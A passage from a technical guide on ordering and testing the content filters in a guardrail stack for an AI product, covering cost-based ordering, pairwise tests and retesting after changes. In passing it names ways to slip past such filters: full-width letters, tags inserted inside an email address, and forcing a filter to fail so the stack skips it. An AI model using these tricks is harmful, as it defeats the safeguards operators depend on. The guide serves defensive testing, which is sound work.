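The guarantees often don't settle the full order, especially among neighboring checks that each judge a message on its own. The engineer can order these by the rule that Paranjape and colleagues proved, running the check with the lowest ratio of cost to rejection rate first.

Suppose a keyword check takes 5 ms and rejects 40% of messages, and a classifier takes 200 ms and rejects 10%. Their ratios are 5/0.4 = 12.5 and 200/0.1 = 2,000, so the keyword check should go first. If the two reject messages independently, the average costs are:

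- keyword check first: 5 + 0.6 × 200 = 125 ms
- classifier first: 200 + 0.9 × 5 = 204.5 ms

This saves computation, but it doesn't speed up answers for customers whose messages get through, because those messages have to pass both checks, which takes 205 ms in either order. Running the checks in parallel could reduce that to 200 ms, but the classifier would then start work on messages that the keyword check is about to reject. NVIDIA also notes that running filters in parallel may not help when they are limited by the processor and can even slow them down.

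The rule may not give the fastest order if the checks reject the same messages. Suppose keyword checks A and B each take 5 ms and reject the same 40% of messages, and classifier C takes 20 ms and rejects half of whatever messages reach it. The ratios give the order A, B, C, which takes 5 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 20 ms on average. But B rejects nothing after A has run, so moving it to the end lowers the average to 5 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 5 = 18.5 ms. The engineer should therefore measure each check's rejection rate on the messages that the earlier checks accept.

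Filters should be reordered for speed only if the new order still meets the stack's guarantees. Moving a fast check ahead of a normalizer might save time, but the check could then miss a forbidden word written in full-width letters.

### Testing pairs of filters

Testing can reveal constraints that the engineer missed. Six filters have 720 possible orders but only 15 pairs, so it makes sense to start by comparing pairs. The engineer runs both orders of each pair on the same texts and examines every difference in the results. Some differences may be what the operator wants, such as when a redactor changes a verdict from "reject" to "accept".

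A second test checks directly for broken guarantees. For each pair of filters j and k, the engineer takes texts that meet j's guarantee, runs k on them, and checks whether the guarantee still holds. If it fails for any text, j has to run after k. The engineer then repeats the test with j and k swapped, so six filters require 30 tests.

One shortcut is to run j again and see whether it changes or rejects the text. This works only if j is idempotent, so it fails for an encoder that turns `&` into `&amp;`.

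The choice of texts matters more than their number. A useful collection includes:

- ordinary messages, which show how often the stack refuses or damages harmless text
- messages that each rewriter changes
- forbidden text with something another filter removes in the middle, such as `ann@<b>ex.org`
- the same text in unusual characters that the normalizer converts
- every label that a redactor can insert, and messages just below and above each length limit

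A program can generate many of the split texts. The address `ann@ex.org` has 10 characters, so there are nine places between them to insert a tag. All nine are worth trying because a redactor may recognize part of the address when the tag is in one place but not in another.

The collection also needs *intermediate outputs*, the texts that filters produce from the original messages, because filters that agree on `se<b>cr<i>et` may still disagree on `secr<i>et`. The engineer therefore runs every filter on each message, adds the outputs to the collection, and runs the filters on those outputs too.

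For six filters, the engineer can stop after four rounds, because only two filters then remain to compare. If every pair gives the same result in either order on all the collected texts, all 720 orders give the same result for the original messages, assuming each filter always treats the same text the same way. Order could still matter for other messages.

If all the filters are fast, the engineer may prefer to test every order. Orders that start with the same filters can share those filters' results, so a stack of six needs at most 1,956 filter runs per message instead of 4,320. At 1 ms per run, 1,000 messages take about 33 minutes. If one filter takes 200 ms instead, the test takes more than 18 hours, and comparing pairs is more practical.

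### Testing the assembled stack

Even if every pair passes, the engineer still has to test the complete stack in the order it will run. The most useful record includes the text after each filter, so that if the final text violates a guarantee, the engineer can see which filter broke it. NVIDIA's software can report which filters ran, each filter's decision and whether it stopped the request. The report in NVIDIA's example omits the text each filter received, so a tester would have to record it separately. The tests should use invented personal data, because the records would otherwise store the information that the redactor removes.

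NVIDIA recommends running filters in sequence during development and testing because this makes problems easier to trace. If the finished product will run some of them in parallel, the engineer should repeat the tests in that mode.

The engineer should also make each filter fail on purpose, for example by running a stripper on text that exceeds its pass limit. The stack should then reject the message. If it skips the failed filter and continues, an attacker could bypass the filter by making it fail.

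Replies need their own tests, particularly in products that run the filters in reverse order on replies. A redactor that safely runs last on requests would then run first on replies, and a stripper running after it could join the pieces of an address that the redactor had missed.

A company that reorders its stack should repeat its attack tests, because a new order can change which attacks succeed. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that the same components in a different sequence are a different system, so a safety estimate for one order doesn't transfer to another. They did not test this claim, because they used a single fixed order in all their experiments.

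### Retesting after a change

Replacing one of six filters directly affects five of the 15 pairs, and adding a seventh creates six new pairs. Testing only those pairs can miss a problem, because the new filter may produce texts that the others have never received. If time allows, the engineer should rerun the complete collection, along with every text that has exposed a fault.

Even small changes to a filter can affect how the stack behaves. Switching a redactor's label from `[EMAIL]` back to `<EMAIL>` would restore the cycle with the stripper, although the redactor would still find the same addresses. A new detection threshold, a different model behind a classifier or a switch to streaming can also change what the next filter receives.

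Software updates can cause problems even if no one edits the stack. The Unicode Consortium promises that normalized text will stay normalized in later versions of the standard, but only if the normalizer's version included every character in the text. An older normalizer can't correctly handle characters added later, so its output may not be normalized under a newer version. Two filters that use different versions of Unicode can therefore treat the same text differently, and updating either one is a reason to test both again.

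Once the stack is in use, the final checks can reveal constraints that the tests missed. For example, a final check for email addresses should find none after the redactor has run, provided the filters work as designed and are in the right order. If it finds one, the engineer can reproduce the case with an invented address, correct the order, and add the new text to the collection.
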